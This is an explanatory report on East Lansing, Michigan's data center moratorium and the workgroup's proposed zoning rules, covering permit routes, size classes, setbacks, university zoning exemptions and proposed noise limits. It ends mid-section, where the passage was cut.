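# East Lansing's data center moratorium and the zoning rules meant to replace it

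## What did East Lansing decide, and how does a city control what is built?

On 17 March 2026 the City Council of East Lansing, Michigan, adopted a six-month moratorium on data centers, the computer-filled buildings that run websites, cloud storage and artificial intelligence. In August 2026 the council extended it by six months, until 17 March 2027, while city staff worked on zoning rules for data centers.

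No company had a proposal before the city when the council took its first vote, which was unanimous, WKAR's *East Lansing passes data center moratorium while evaluating zoning ordinances* (2026) reported. Staff asked for the extra months so that they could meet experts before recommending anything, according to East Lansing Info's *East Lansing Plans ‘Data Week’ Ahead of Proposed Data Center Regulations*. (WKAR is the public broadcaster at Michigan State University, and East Lansing Info is a local news site.)

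The rules are still proposals from a workgroup of city departments and commissions, and they will not bind anyone until the council adopts an ordinance. They would confine data centers to industrial land, limit their size and noise, forbid cooling systems that evaporate large amounts of water, and require developers to put up money for closing the site. East Lansing Info's *New Data Center Regulations Previewed at Community Meeting*, published in late October 2026, gave 17 November as the earliest date on which the council could receive a draft, with late December or early 2027 more likely.

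### What a data center is

A data center is a building that houses computers for storing, processing and sending digital data, with the power and cooling they need. The University of Michigan's *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026), a guide for local officials, defines the term more broadly to include single rooms, so a small firm's server closet also counts. Because the term is so loose, the number of data centers in Michigan is uncertain. The guide cites a federal atlas that lists nine and local reporting that puts the number at about 44.

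When someone streams a film or checks a bank balance, the request travels to a data center over fiber-optic cable. Networking equipment passes it to a server, one of many computers stacked in racks, which looks up or calculates the answer and sends it back. Much of the other machinery keeps the servers running, for example by protecting them from fluctuations in the electricity supply or by controlling temperature and humidity. Cooling is a large part of the job because nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Most of what worries neighbors (the hum of fans and chillers, the water use, the power demand) comes from running the servers and removing their heat.

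Data centers operated in Michigan for years without much public debate, until they grew larger. The University of Michigan guide attributes part of the growth to cloud services and internet-connected appliances, and the very largest buildings to generative AI. Training a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can keep thousands of specialized chips working on one calculation for weeks, so it helps to put the chips close together. The finished model then needs more computing for every answer it gives. The City of Spokane (2026), citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gave a projection that data centers will use nearly 12% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4.4% in 2023.

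Developers look for enough land, a transmission line with spare capacity, fast fiber, tax breaks and, if they plan to cool with water, a good water source. Michigan recently expanded its tax breaks, and the University of Michigan guide links the search for much larger sites in the state to that expansion.

East Lansing's principal planner, Landon Bartley, sorted data centers into three kinds at a Planning Commission meeting on 13 May 2026, according to East Lansing Info's *East Lansing Weighs Data Center Rules Ahead of Moratorium Deadline*. An enterprise center is private, owned by an organization such as a bank or hospital that runs its own computing there. The owner of a colocation center leases space to tenants. Hyperscale centers are enormous, and residents were mainly concerned about these.

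"Hyperscale" refers to a data center's size, but it has no agreed definition. The University of Michigan guide uses it for data centers with more than 5,000 servers and a footprint of anywhere from 10,000 to millions of square feet. East Lansing's workgroup uses it for buildings above its 250,000-square-foot "standard" class and under 500,000 square feet. A 50,000-square-foot building with 6,000 servers would therefore be hyperscale by the guide's definition and standard by the workgroup's. This report uses the workgroup's definition from here on because it is the one that would apply in East Lansing.

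### The city and the people who decide

East Lansing lies next to Lansing, the state capital, and is home to Michigan State University. The 2020 census counted a little under 48,000 residents. The city has very little industrial land, only about eight parcels in two zones.

The five-member City Council, which includes Mayor Erik Altmann, makes the city's laws, and the Planning Commission advises it on zoning. After the March vote, the commission had until 17 September to study data centers and was then to send the council its findings and any recommendations on a draft ordinance, according to FOX 47 News' *East Lansing Reviews Data Center Zoning Laws* (2026). Bartley and the other staff planners write the drafts and handle developers' applications.

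### One building, three routes

A zoning ordinance is a city law that sets which uses are allowed on which land, and on what conditions. It consists of a map that divides the city into zones and a text that gives the rules for each zone. The state's Michigan Zoning Enabling Act gives East Lansing the authority to have one. The stated purposes of the version in force in June 2022 include keeping incompatible uses apart and controlling noise, vibration and other irritants (City of East Lansing, 2022). That version defines specific uses such as kennels and "household pet daycare", but not data centers.

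Suppose a developer wants to build a 40,000-square-foot data center, which has a little less than an acre of floor space. The approval process depends almost entirely on how the ordinance treats data centers on the chosen site.

If the site is in a zone where data centers are an ordinary permitted use, the developer can build by right, which means without a discretionary vote, once staff confirm that the building meets the written rules. The developer files a site plan, which is a set of scale drawings showing features such as the building, parking, lighting and wetlands. Under the 2022 ordinance, other city departments have eight working days to report on the plan, and the city's environment and transportation commissions get notice of every application. Staff also schedule a Planning Commission hearing, so neighbors may well have a chance to speak. But the city must approve a plan that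 meets the ordinance's standards, complies with other laws and fits the objectives of the comprehensive plan, the city's long-range policy for its land. It can attach conditions, such as ones to ensure that public services can handle the extra load, as long as they relate to standards already in the ordinance. If the ordinance has no noise standard for data centers, an objection about noise is much weaker.

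The council faced the limits of this route on the same evening it adopted the moratorium. A developer wanted to build a 13-story apartment block on Albert Avenue, downtown, and needed the city's approval because the design exceeded eight stories. East Lansing Info's *East Lansing Council Delays Vote on Apartment, Places Moratorium on Data Centers* reported that a building within the height limit could get administrative approval without coming before the council. It also wouldn't have to meet the city's rule that a quarter of the units in new downtown housing diversify the housing stock. Altmann pointed out that something would eventually be built on the lot, and that the council might not have the same leverage over a different project. A data center allowed by right would put the council in a similar position.

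A special use permit is case-by-case approval, after a public hearing, of a use that a zone allows only on stated conditions. Where a data center needs one, a board, a commission or the City Council makes the decision instead of staff, and considers the specific project and site. A design that causes no trouble at the far end of an industrial road might be rejected beside a nursing home. The workgroup recommends this route for data centers, and it would give residents a formal say on each proposal. But the decision must be based on the conditions in the ordinance, not on the project's popularity, so the exact wording and numbers matter nearly as much as they do for a building allowed by right.

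If the site is in a zone that does not allow data centers at all, such as a residential zone, the developer needs a rezoning. This is a change to the zoning map that moves a piece of land from one zone to another. A special use permit is not enough, because it can only allow a use that the zone already provides for. Under the 2022 ordinance, the owners of most of the land can petition for a rezoning, or the City Council can start the process itself. The Planning Commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the council holds a second hearing before it votes.

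In a rezoning the council has to think beyond the building in front of it. It considers whether the change fits the comprehensive plan, what it would do to public services, and whether the land suits the new uses at least as well as the current ones. It also considers whether *all* the uses in the new zone would be compatible with the surroundings, because the new zoning stays with the land even if the project falls through. If the council moved a field into the city's Manufacturing zone for the invented data center and the developer then walked away, the next owner could propose a food plant or a vehicle repair shop. (An owner can offer conditions along with the request, which may narrow this down.)

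Neighboring landowners can also make a rezoning harder to pass at this stage. If the owners of 20% of the land within 100 feet of the site, not counting publicly owned land, sign a written protest, the rezoning needs the votes of two-thirds of all council members, which is four on a council of five.

Under the workgroup's proposal, a company with a site outside the industrial zones would need the council to rezone the land first, and would then need a special use permit for the building. Bartley expects that any large data center would have to go through both steps, because there are so few existing industrial parcels. East Lansing Info's October report describes applicants obtaining a special use permit "to rezone land", which incorrectly combines two separate procedures.

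### Changing the words or changing the map

The workgroup is developing text amendments, which change the wording of the zoning ordinance but leave the zoning map as it is. It is not proposing any rezoning. New wording for the Manufacturing zone applies to every parcel in that zone, while a rezoning typically concerns one site and one owner. Both kinds of change go through the Planning Commission and the council.

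A council vote for the new rules would therefore approve no building and add no industrial land, but it would establish data centers as a lawful use somewhere in East Lansing. In May, Bartley told the Planning Commission that there was "essentially nowhere" to put one, East Lansing Info reported. Some people oppose such rules because they permit data centers as well as regulate them. In Mason, a nearby city, residents feared that a new data center ordinance would encourage development and began petitioning for a referendum on it. The Mason council repealed the ordinance the day before East Lansing adopted its pause, according to WKAR.

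### A pause and a ban

A moratorium temporarily stops a city from accepting or approving applications for one kind of development, without changing the zoning text or map. Existing businesses can keep operating, as the City of Mattoon, Illinois, explained in *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Companies can also keep asking questions. Bartley said in October that East Lansing had received "quite a few inquiries" before and during its moratorium, but no formal application. The moratorium could also end early. In March, staff agreed to tell council members about informal inquiries, and the council could then discuss shortening the moratorium or lifting it early.

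A moratorium is usually meant to gain time for writing rules. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, a policy guide from a research group critical of the AI industry, recommends at least 180 days so that residents can take part. East Lansing's moratorium was originally set for six months, or 184 days.

A ban, unlike a moratorium, has no expiry date, but a moratorium can lead to one. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute. Michigan cities have less room to do this because state law restricts exclusionary zoning, which shuts a lawful land use out of a community entirely. When some members of the public asked Mason to prohibit data centers, city staff replied that the state does not allow "exclusionary or arbitrary" zoning, WKAR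 (2026) reported in February. Staff thought that even requiring very large distances from homes could amount to exclusion in practice. This was the staff's interpretation, not a court ruling, but officials in Lansing have been similarly careful. Councilmember Trini Pehlivanoglu said that Lansing would use its six-month pause to draft regulations and could not promise to stay free of data centers forever, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026).

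This makes the rules that follow the pause the most important part for East Lansing. If the city has not adopted a new ordinance or further extended the pause by 17 March 2027, it will have to judge any application under its existing zoning text.

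## Why did the city pause data centers when nobody had applied, and why did it need longer?

The council acted in March because of the existing zoning code. According to the moratorium's agenda item, the code did not adequately account for how data centers might affect the environment, public health and safety, the look and character of the community, or other land uses. City Attorney Steven Joppich also told the council that the ordinance had "some areas of uncertainty" about how the city would process any application, East Lansing Info reported.

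The city's two industrial zones show what he may have had in mind. The Office Industrial Park zone allows research and development labs but not most manufacturing, assembling or processing. A developer could argue that a data center is more like a lab than a factory, while a neighbor could object that it processes data. They would then disagree over whether "processing" in the code means only processing goods. A similar dispute could arise in the Manufacturing zone, which allows light industry such as food production. If staff agreed with the developer, the data center might be allowed by right, with no noise or water standard written for it. If they disagreed, the developer could appeal, and the city would have to work out its data center policy during a dispute over a specific project.

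Bartley's view in May was that the city already had almost no place for a data center. One reason to pause anyway was that a developer could still have asked the council to rezone some land. If the council had agreed, the data center would have been built under zoning rules that set no standards for it. Another reason is that Michigan restricts exclusionary zoning, so a city with no place for a lawful use could face a complaint. The city can probably answer that complaint better if it is already writing rules for data centers.

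By March, pauses were also common in Michigan. In late February WKAR counted at least 27 communities with active moratoriums, and a bipartisan group of state lawmakers had just introduced bills to pause approvals of new data centers statewide until 1 April 2027. Data center proposals in Mason and Lansing had already caused a public outcry. As more communities paused, a developer looking for a site in mid-Michigan had more reason to try the ones that hadn't.

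### Singh's reservation

Councilmember Kerry Ebersole Singh joined the unanimous vote but worried about what the city might be giving up. She argued that data centers could meaningfully diversify the tax base, and that some developers offer "pretty significant community benefit packages", meaning money or services for the host community. WKAR reported that East Lansing was starting its budget season with a significant deficit, which made the possible benefits more attractive.

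The deficit is a weaker argument against a six-month pause than it first seems. A data center that nobody had yet designed could not have paid much property tax in time for the budget the council was about to write. A benefit package might have brought in money sooner, depending on its terms. But Singh was mostly concerned about later years, and a delay would affect those only if it led a developer to build somewhere else.

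Staff partly guarded against that by promising to report informal inquiries to the council, which could then reconsider the pause early. No inquiry, however large, would end the pause automatically, so the decision was left to the council's judgment. The safeguard also relied on developers approaching a city they knew could not accept an application.

### Was it worth pausing early?

A moratorium does little about a project that is already approved. Lyon Township, in southeast Michigan, adopted a 180-day moratorium in May 2026 after approving Project Flex, a planned campus of 1.8 million square feet, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers* (2026). The moratorium applies only to new applications. The campus would be more than three times the largest size East Lansing's workgroup has suggested for a data center.

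East Lansing adopted its pause while it had no applications, which avoided a problem that Garfield Township, near Traverse City, faced. In July, Garfield Township still had to add a moratorium procedure to its zoning ordinance before it could pause data centers, and in the meantime a developer submitted plans for a small one on 3.45 acres. The planning director said the site plan was incomplete and the township could not consider it for approval until the developer updated it, according to The Ticker's *Garfield Township Tees Up Data Center Moratorium; Incomplete Application Submitted for Project*.

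The objection to a pause is that it drives investors away. Michigan Public reported that when Lansing debated its own moratorium, Jason Brown, a representative of the pipe trades union UA Local 333, said it felt like a refusal to hear new ideas about growth. Tim Daman of the Lansing Regional Chamber of Commerce worried about the signal to companies that might otherwise consider the city. "We may never know the opportunities we'll miss," he said in FOX 47 News' *Lansing City Council to discuss data center moratorium*.

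Daman's point is hard to test because a company that rules out a city has no reason to announce it. For East Lansing, the best evidence is Bartley's statement in October that the city had received "quite a few inquiries" before and during the moratorium, but no formal applications.

The lack of applications is weak evidence of whether the moratorium deterred developers, because the city could not consider any during the pause and there was hardly any land to apply for before it. Some inquiries came after March, so the moratorium did not put off every developer. Companies had also been asking about East Lansing before the council voted, so the concern behind the pause had some basis.

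On the other hand, an inquiry may be only a phone call, and Bartley distinguished between "interest" and "real, formal interest" when he spoke to residents, according to East Lansing Info. "Quite a few" could mean that inquiries fell sharply after March or that they rose, and it doesn't show whether the callers wanted a few thousand square feet or several hundred thousand. A monthly count with rough building sizes would largely answer Singh's question. Staff should be able to produce one if they have been reporting inquiries to the council as they agreed to.

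Some Lansing residents also feared that a moratorium would send developers to other cities. This risk shrank for a while for East Lansing because its neighbors paused too. Meridian Township's board voted unanimously for a six-month moratorium on 19 May, and Lansing followed in July. Developers still had options farther away, such as Lowell Township, outside Grand Rapids, which Michigan Public (2026) reported had rejected a moratorium the day before Meridian adopted one. Counted from the votes, the neighbors' six-month pauses would end in mid-November in Meridian and mid-January 2027 in Lansing. Unless both extend their pauses, East Lansing will be closed to applications while at least one of them is open.

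East Lansing probably lost little during the first six months of the moratorium. Any large project would have needed a rezoning, and the council would have been unwise to grant one without rules for what could then be built. The extension is harder to justify on these grounds, because what the city loses by waiting depends on how long it waits. Inquiries arrived during the pause, and the council chose to extend it.

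### The workgroup and its report

The detailed work started slowly. When Bartley spoke to the Planning Commission on 13 May, eight weeks into the six-month moratorium, the workgroup had not begun its regular meetings. According to East Lansing Info, members from the Planning Department, the Department of Public Works, the Commission on the Environment and the Planning Commission would start meeting bi-weekly a few weeks later. Bartley hoped to bring their recommendations to the council on 21 July.

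The schedule was tight. If "bi-weekly" meant every two weeks and the group started in early June, it had time for about four meetings before 21 July. After that, 58 days would remain until the moratorium expired on 17 September. In that time, staff had to turn the recommendations into an ordinance, the Planning Commission and the council each had to hold a public hearing, and the council had to vote. Any serious disagreement over the wording would probably have used up the time.

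The group could build on a document that planning staff had already prepared for the commission. It listed the main worries about data centers, including air pollution, damage to natural features, noise, and the use of water and electricity. It also suggested policies to consider, such as writing protections for residents' quality of life into the city's industrial zoning, looking for ways to connect data centers with other industrial infrastructure, and requiring property tax guarantees from developers.

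After months of meetings the workgroup produced a final report on what data centers are, how they affect the environment and how other municipalities regulate them, along with six proposed policies. East Lansing Info described three of the proposals in some detail:

- The city should examine whether its existing industrial zones are suitable for data centers.
- A data center should need a special use permit and a public hearing instead of being allowed by right.
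- The city should require green building practices, such as closed-loop cooling, which circulates the same water again and again instead of evaporating it.

The proposal on industrial zones was still a question for the city to study, while the one on permits was nearly specific enough for staff to write into the ordinance. By the community meeting on 22 October, the workgroup was recommending that data centers be allowed only in industrial zones. It had also proposed numbers for some of its other ideas, such as decibel limits for noise and maximum floor areas.

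It is unclear how far behind schedule the work was by late summer. East Lansing Info's 1 October article dates the staff's preliminary report to August, several weeks after the July target. But the article links to an earlier story about the 13 May meeting, where Bartley made the same point about the shortage of land, so the August date may be a mistake. Either way, staff were not ready to make final recommendations when the council took up the extension that month.

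### Why another six months?

By 12 August, about five weeks before the moratorium would have expired, the council had extended it. Staff wanted time to consult experts. Altmann gave a political reason for taking care over the rules, saying that proposing stricter requirements from the start would spare the city the backlash some nearby communities had faced (Roth, 2026, *East Lansing extends data center moratorium as it plans zoning changes*).

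Altmann's argument works for residents who think the rules are too weak, since stricter standards may win them over. In Mason, where nearly all the speakers at a February meeting opposed the city's new data center ordinance, resident Megan Short called it "the welcome mat" and argued that projects should require a special use permit, WKAR reported. East Lansing's workgroup recommends requiring one, which would meet her complaint. But Mason's ordinance already covered noise, screening and the distance between buildings and property lines, and people opposed it anyway. Stricter standards do much less for residents who don't want a data center under any rules, and a city cannot keep tightening its standards to satisfy them without running into the state's limits on exclusion.

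Strict rules also make Singh's concern more pressing, because each added requirement may raise a developer's costs or leave fewer workable sites, making the city less likely to collect the taxes she hoped for. Some of the requirements may be well worth that risk, but a council with a deficit has to weigh it.

East Lansing might have run out of time even if staff had not wanted to talk to experts. Other Michigan communities had the same difficulty. Genoa Township gave its pause a one-time, six-month extension, according to WHMI's *Genoa Township Board Extends Data Center Moratorium*. Portage paused for a full year and may still need longer. McNeill (2026), in *Portage may have to extend data center moratorium*, reported that the city's development officer, Peter Dame, told the city council in September that Portage had a model ordinance, but that it needed changes and the city first had to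 finish a wider plan for rezoning industrial and commercial land.

Portage's experience helps explain why a city can't just copy another community's ordinance and be done in a month. A template can supply a definition of a data center and a list of topics to regulate, but the city still has to work out which of its parcels are suitable, how close the nearest homes are and how much water its system can spare. East Lansing had to answer these questions with only about eight industrial parcels available.

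### What the extra months were used for

By the start of October, staff had discussed draft ordinance language with two Michigan State University professors, Erik Nordman of the agricultural, food and resource economics department and Jean Hardy of the media and information department. Bartley told East Lansing Info that their response was generally positive, but that they pointed out some inconsistencies and suggested that the rules distinguish between data centers of different scales. They also gave advice on the requirements a data center must meet to receive state tax breaks, such as clean energy sourcing.

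In May, Bartley described three kinds of data center, distinguished partly by who owns and uses the building. The proposal that staff previewed in October instead had three classes based on floor area, which fits the advice about scale. Size is easier to regulate because staff can measure floor area from the plans, whereas a company that builds a data center for its own use can later lease part of it to tenants without any change the neighbors would notice. Size classes also let the city set lighter requirements for a small server building than for one the size of a supermarket. The professors may not have been the only reason for the change, but it is the clearest sign in the October proposal of the consultation's effect.

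Nordman and Hardy could help with the economics of data centers and their place in a community, but noise limits and cooling rules also raise engineering questions. At the start of October, staff were still contacting other experts for technical analysis, although Bartley hoped to introduce the ordinance to the council on 17 November.

The city also planned a Data Week for 19–23 October, with events around East Lansing and the university. The tentative program opened with a presentation to the Commission on the Environment about the environmental effects of data centers. Bartley was still hoping to find a good speaker for it. A lunchtime session was planned that day at the university's Center for Ethically and Socially Responsible Leadership. The Quello Center, which studies communication and media policy at the university, was interested in hosting an event on Tuesday, and the MSU Research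 Foundation was to hold a summit on data science and AI on Wednesday. Thursday's program included a cybersecurity class at the public library.

Some Data Week events had only a loose connection to zoning, and the workgroup had finished its report before the week began. The week was therefore better suited to informing the public, and the officials who would later vote, than to shaping the first draft. Soon after the March vote, resident Danita Brandt told FOX 47 News that she expected thorough discussion and public meetings, with "all the facts and all the numbers", before the city made any decision.

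The community meeting on Thursday, 22 October, came closest to what Brandt had asked for. Staff previewed the proposed limits, and residents said that hyperscale buildings were too big for East Lansing and asked whether data centers would raise electricity rates. The meeting also covered the non-disclosure agreements that some cities have signed with developers, which keep projects out of public view. The workgroup hoped to restrict such agreements between applicants and East Lansing's officials, staff and contractors, but it was waiting for the city attorney to confirm what the city can legally do.

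The meeting did not replace the formal hearings, which can begin only once the council receives a draft ordinance. Introducing the draft on 17 November would have left four months for the hearings before the moratorium expires. If the draft arrives at the end of December, which Bartley thought more likely, the city will have about eleven weeks.

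## Where could a data center go, and how big could it be?

The workgroup's proposal would allow data centers only in the city's two industrial zones, Manufacturing and Office Industrial Park. East Lansing Info reported in October that the zones have just eight parcels, totaling 15 to 20 acres, and that Michigan State University (MSU) owns two of the eight. That is enough land for a few small data centers, but a large one would probably need a rezoning.

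### The two zones

The Manufacturing zone is for light industry. The Office Industrial Park zone allows research labs, recreation facilities, and the production of mass timber (large structural panels and beams made from layers of wood), according to East Lansing Info. A data center in either zone would have cooling fans that run day and night. The noise might bother people using a recreation facility next door more than people working in a repair shop.

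The *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006) allows rules to differ from one zone to another, though they must be uniform for each class of building within a zone. The council could, for example, allow only the smallest data centers in the Office Industrial Park zone. East Lansing Info's account of the proposal doesn't mention different rules for different zones.

The ordinance will also have to address computers outside the industrial zones. If it defines data centers broadly enough to include server rooms, a hospital could be barred from adding one. Existing server rooms could stay, because state law lets a lawful use continue after the zoning changes.

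One nearby draft avoids this problem by giving small centers their own rules. Williamstown Township's *Zoning Revisions Regarding Data Centers* (2026), which the planning firm McKenna prepared in March, would allow a center that serves one organization and draws under 150 kilowatts with site plan approval. The center would follow its zone's ordinary building distances. Colocation and hyperscale centers could go only in one planned development district and would need a more demanding review. East Lansing could give its smallest size class a similar exemption, but East Lansing Info has not reported a plan to do so.

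### How much building fits on the land

The workgroup suggested three size classes: micro, under 10,000 gross square feet; standard, under 250,000; and hyperscale, under 500,000. Gross square footage normally counts every floor of a building, including corridors and equipment rooms. For comparison, a city staff member told residents that the Meijer supermarket on Lake Lansing Road is 221,000 square feet. A data center of that size would be near the top of the standard class, and the largest hyperscale center would be more than twice as big.

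A one-story building of 250,000 square feet covers 5.7 acres, and one of 500,000 square feet covers 11.5 acres. The average industrial parcel in East Lansing is only 1.9 to 2.5 acres.

A building can't cover its whole lot either, because it needs room for parking, generators, electrical equipment and drainage. If it covers half of a 2.5-acre parcel, each floor has about 54,000 square feet. A 40,000-square-foot data center would fit on one floor, but 250,000 square feet would take five floors and 500,000 would take ten. Some data centers have several floors, mostly where land is expensive, but servers and batteries are heavy, so stacking them makes the structure cost more.

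A developer could also combine parcels, if they adjoin and the owners agree to sell. But even if all eight were side by side, a one-story building on half the land would have 327,000 to 436,000 square feet, still below the hyperscale limit. A one-story, 500,000-square-foot data center covering half its lot would need 23 acres. Rezoning that much land would more than double the city's industrial land.

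One of the eight parcels may be much larger than the average and big enough to be useful. If it had ten acres, it could hold a one-story building of more than 200,000 square feet, and the other seven would be very small. The council should have a list of the parcel sizes before it votes so it can check whether such a site exists.

The 500,000-square-foot limit would therefore matter mainly on land that the council rezones later. If the council agrees with the residents who objected to hyperscale centers, it could drop that class and cap data centers at 250,000 square feet, since state law lets a city limit building size.

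The wording also has to specify whether the limit applies to each building or to a whole project. Four 450,000-square-foot buildings would match the total floor area of Lyon Township's Project Flex, but each would be under East Lansing's limit.

Floor area is also only a rough guide to a data center's effects, because two buildings of the same size can use very different amounts of electricity. Williamstown Township's draft classifies data centers mostly by power. A colocation center typically uses 10 to 60 megawatts and a hyperscale center at least 100. By that measure, the 24-megawatt data center that the company Deep Green proposed for downtown Lansing would be in the colocation range.

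Power use is a better indicator than size of how much heat a data center produces, and so how much cooling it needs. But the township's power ranges have gaps. A one-megawatt center is too big for the small types and too small for colocation, and an 80-megawatt center falls between colocation and hyperscale. An owner can also raise power use by installing denser servers, without changing the outside of the building. East Lansing could keep its size classes, which staff can check on a drawing, and add a power limit for each class.

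### Distance from the neighbors

A setback is the minimum distance between a building and the edge of its lot. East Lansing Info's report on the October preview mentions no setbacks for data centers, so they might follow the existing setbacks in the two zones. The workgroup wants developers to post a bond for landscaping, which suggests that it expects some planting or screening. Its noise limits would apply at the property line, which could push loud equipment toward the middle of a site.

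Williamstown Township's draft does specify distances. For colocation, hyperscale and container centers (portable ones built into shipping containers), it would require buildings and equipment to be at least:

- 100 feet from the front lot line, or more along Grand River Avenue;
- 300 feet from the lot line of any residential property;
- 150 feet from the lot line of any other property.

These distances would leave almost nothing to build on in East Lansing. A square 2.5-acre lot is 330 feet on each side. Taking 150 feet off each side and the back, and 100 feet off the front, leaves a space 30 feet by 80 feet, about the floor area of a large house. If there were a home next door, no space would remain.

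The table gives the smallest lot that would fit the largest building in each of East Lansing's classes under the township's setbacks. The lot sizes are for a square, one-story building with a street in front and no homes next to it.

| East Lansing class | Upper limit on floor area | Ground covered | Lot needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 10,000 sq ft | 0.2 acres | 3.2 acres |
| Standard | 250,000 sq ft | 5.7 acres | 13.8 acres |
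| Hyperscale | 500,000 sq ft | 11.5 acres | 22.1 acres |

The largest micro center would not fit on an average East Lansing parcel. If the city copied the township's numbers, it would nearly exclude data centers from the only zones that allow them, which could conflict with the state's restriction on exclusionary zoning.

On a large rezoned site, however, a 300-foot gap between a data center and the nearest residential lot would be practical. East Lansing could require a longer distance for each larger size class. A small building on an existing parcel could then meet the rule, and a hyperscale center would have to be much farther from residential lots.

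### Which decision gives the city more control?

A large data center would probably need both a rezoning and a special use permit, and the two decisions give the city very different powers.

State law limits the city's freedom to refuse a special use permit. Under the Michigan Legislature's act, a request "shall be approved" if it complies with the standards in the zoning ordinance, the conditions imposed under it, and other applicable laws. *Special Land Use*, an answer from the public advice service Ask Extension, explains that this duty applies to the board, commission or official deciding the request. The elected council has the same duty if the ordinance gives it the decision.

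The standards can still leave room for judgment. The act requires them to ensure that a project is compatible with neighboring land uses, the natural environment and the capacity of public services. Suppose a developer meets every numerical limit on size and noise. If the council refused the permit because 200 residents had objected, the developer would have a strong case against the city. But if city engineers showed that the water main couldn't supply the building, the council could refuse the permit under the public services standard. It could also approve the project on the condition that the water supply be adequate. Either way, it would have to state its findings and the basis for its decision.

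After the city approves a data center, the conditions of approval can change only if the city and the landowner both agree. If the city accepted a weak plan for screening the generators, it could not tighten that condition a year later without the landowner's agreement, even if neighbors complained.

Under state law, anyone who owns property or occupies a building within 300 feet of a data center's proposed site can request a hearing on the permit. The workgroup would require a hearing for every data center. At least 15 days before a hearing, the city must mail or deliver notices to owners and occupants within the same 300 feet. People farther away might learn of the hearing only from the newspaper notice, even if they would be close enough to hear the data center.

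Case-by-case approval is better for East Lansing than letting developers build by right. Lansing's proposed ordinance would also require it for all data centers. "You can't just buy an industrial parcel and put a data center there," Councilmember Deyanira Nevarez Martinez said in FOX 47 News' *Lansing moves toward temporary data center moratorium*.

A rezoning gives the council much more freedom to refuse. It changes the zoning ordinance, so the council is making law, and nothing in the act requires it to approve a request that meets certain standards. The council can consider questions that no permit standard would cover, such as whether it wants more industrial land in that part of the city. Approval ordinarily takes a majority of all the members, which is three votes in East Lansing.

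This freedom has limits. Michigan State University Extension's *Restrictions on Zoning Authority* (2002), last revised in March 2026, explains that zoning must serve a legitimate public purpose and can't take away all economically viable use of a property. A council also can't make a rezoning depend on the neighbors' approval. But the guide cites the Michigan Supreme Court case *Schwartz v City of Flint* for the principle that courts cannot legislate in a city's place.

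The drawback of a rezoning is that the city can't write the conditions itself. The owner may offer conditions in writing and the city may accept them, but the city can't require the owner to offer any in order to get the rezoning. If the owner doesn't meet the conditions by any deadline the city sets, the land goes back to its former zone.

The power to refuse can still lead to better offers, as the Deep Green proposal showed. In December 2025, Lansing's planning commission voted 4–3 against recommending the rezoning. The company's new request included commitments it had made during the hearings, including some on noise limits and the building's design. In March 2026, the commission voted 5–2 to recommend approval, and three of the members who had voted no switched sides, WKAR reported. The votes were only advice to the Lansing City Council, but the first gave the company a reason to put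 its promises into the request.

A rezoning can also limit which industrial uses are allowed. Deep Green's proposal would have rezoned the four downtown properties as industrial, but only for a data center and its supporting facilities, according to FOX 47 News' *Public hearing next month for potential data center in Lansing*.

East Lansing's council has the broadest power to refuse a large data center when it decides whether to rezone the site, which comes before the special use permit. That permit gives the city more control over how the building operates, but once the site is rezoned, the council must grant the permit if the project meets the standards. Doubts about the location or about having a hyperscale center in the city are therefore best settled at the rezoning.

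The existing industrial parcels need no rezoning, so the council would not have that broader choice there. The city's control over data centers on those parcels would depend on the permit standards it is now writing.

### What if the university owns the land?

The city may not have either kind of control over the two parcels that MSU owns. Michigan Public reported in August 2026 that the state's public universities do not have to follow local zoning laws because they have a degree of constitutional autonomy. The report was about the University of Michigan, but it described the exemption as applying to public universities across the state.

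MSU is very likely exempt from zoning too, based on Michigan Public's report and Michigan State University Extension's guide. The guide says many public universities are exempt, depending on the law that created each one, and it lists the MSU act among the relevant laws. The list isn't proof by itself, because it also includes the acts for a few private colleges, and the guide says most private colleges are subject to zoning.

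MSU could then build its own data center on the two parcels, or elsewhere on its land in the city, without a special use permit. The size classes and any other limits in the zoning ordinance would not apply. East Lansing Info's reports do not mention any university plan to build one.

If MSU sold the parcels to a company, the ordinary zoning rules would apply to the buyer. A lease would be harder to judge, because the university would still own the land while a private business ran the data center. According to the guide, Michigan courts distinguish between governmental functions and business activities when a city claims exemption from its own zoning. A court might make a similar distinction for a university, but the guide doesn't address that. If MSU keeps both parcels for itself, private developers will have six left, or about 11 to 15 acres if the parcels are average size.

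The computing facility that the University of Michigan plans to build in Ypsilanti Township shows how an exemption can work. The university's partner is Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal research center that works on nuclear weapons. The university bought 124 acres beside a 20-acre parcel it already owned, according to Michigan Public's *U of M purchases 124 acres in Ypsilanti Township as potential site* (2026). The combined 144 acres are at least seven times the size of all of East Lansing's industrial land.

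404 Media's *University Claims Withholding Water From Nuclear Weapons Data Center Is 'Unlawfully Discriminatory'* puts the building at 220,000 square feet, while Government Technology puts it at 290,000. Under East Lansing's proposed classes, it would be a standard data center at the smaller size and a hyperscale center at the larger. The university says the facility is for research and is not a commercial data center.

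Ypsilanti Township opposes the project but accepts that its zoning doesn't apply. The township's *Data Center Information* tells residents that the university is exempt and pays no property taxes. The dispute is now about other issues, including the water supply. 404 Media reported that a yearlong pause would prevent the data center from connecting to the local water system, and that the university has threatened legal action over it.

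Some state lawmakers want to limit the exemption. State Representative Jimmie Wilson Jr., whose district includes Ypsilanti, planned to propose a constitutional amendment that would make state universities, including MSU, follow local zoning, according to Government Technology. In June 2026, Wilson and two colleagues introduced narrower bills. These would apply to property that the University of Michigan acquires after 1 January 2027, according to MLive's *Lawmakers aim to force University of Michigan to follow local zoning rules* (2026). Even if the legislature extended the bills to MSU, the 2027 cutoff would exclude the two East Lansing parcels, because MSU already owns them.

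## How would the noise limits work?

The workgroup proposes four noise limits at the adjacent property lines for data centers that have to follow East Lansing's zoning. The limits for noise in general are 55 dBA by day and 45 dBA at night. To control low hums, the workgroup also proposes limits of 65 dBC by day and 55 dBC at night. East Lansing Info compared 55 dBA to a coffee maker brewing, 45 dBA to a quiet room air conditioner, and 55 dBC to a large commercial air conditioning unit 100 feet away.

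The night limits matter more because a data center runs around the clock. Its fans may slow down in cooler night air, but a building that barely meets the daytime limits would have to get 10 dB quieter every evening.

### What makes the noise

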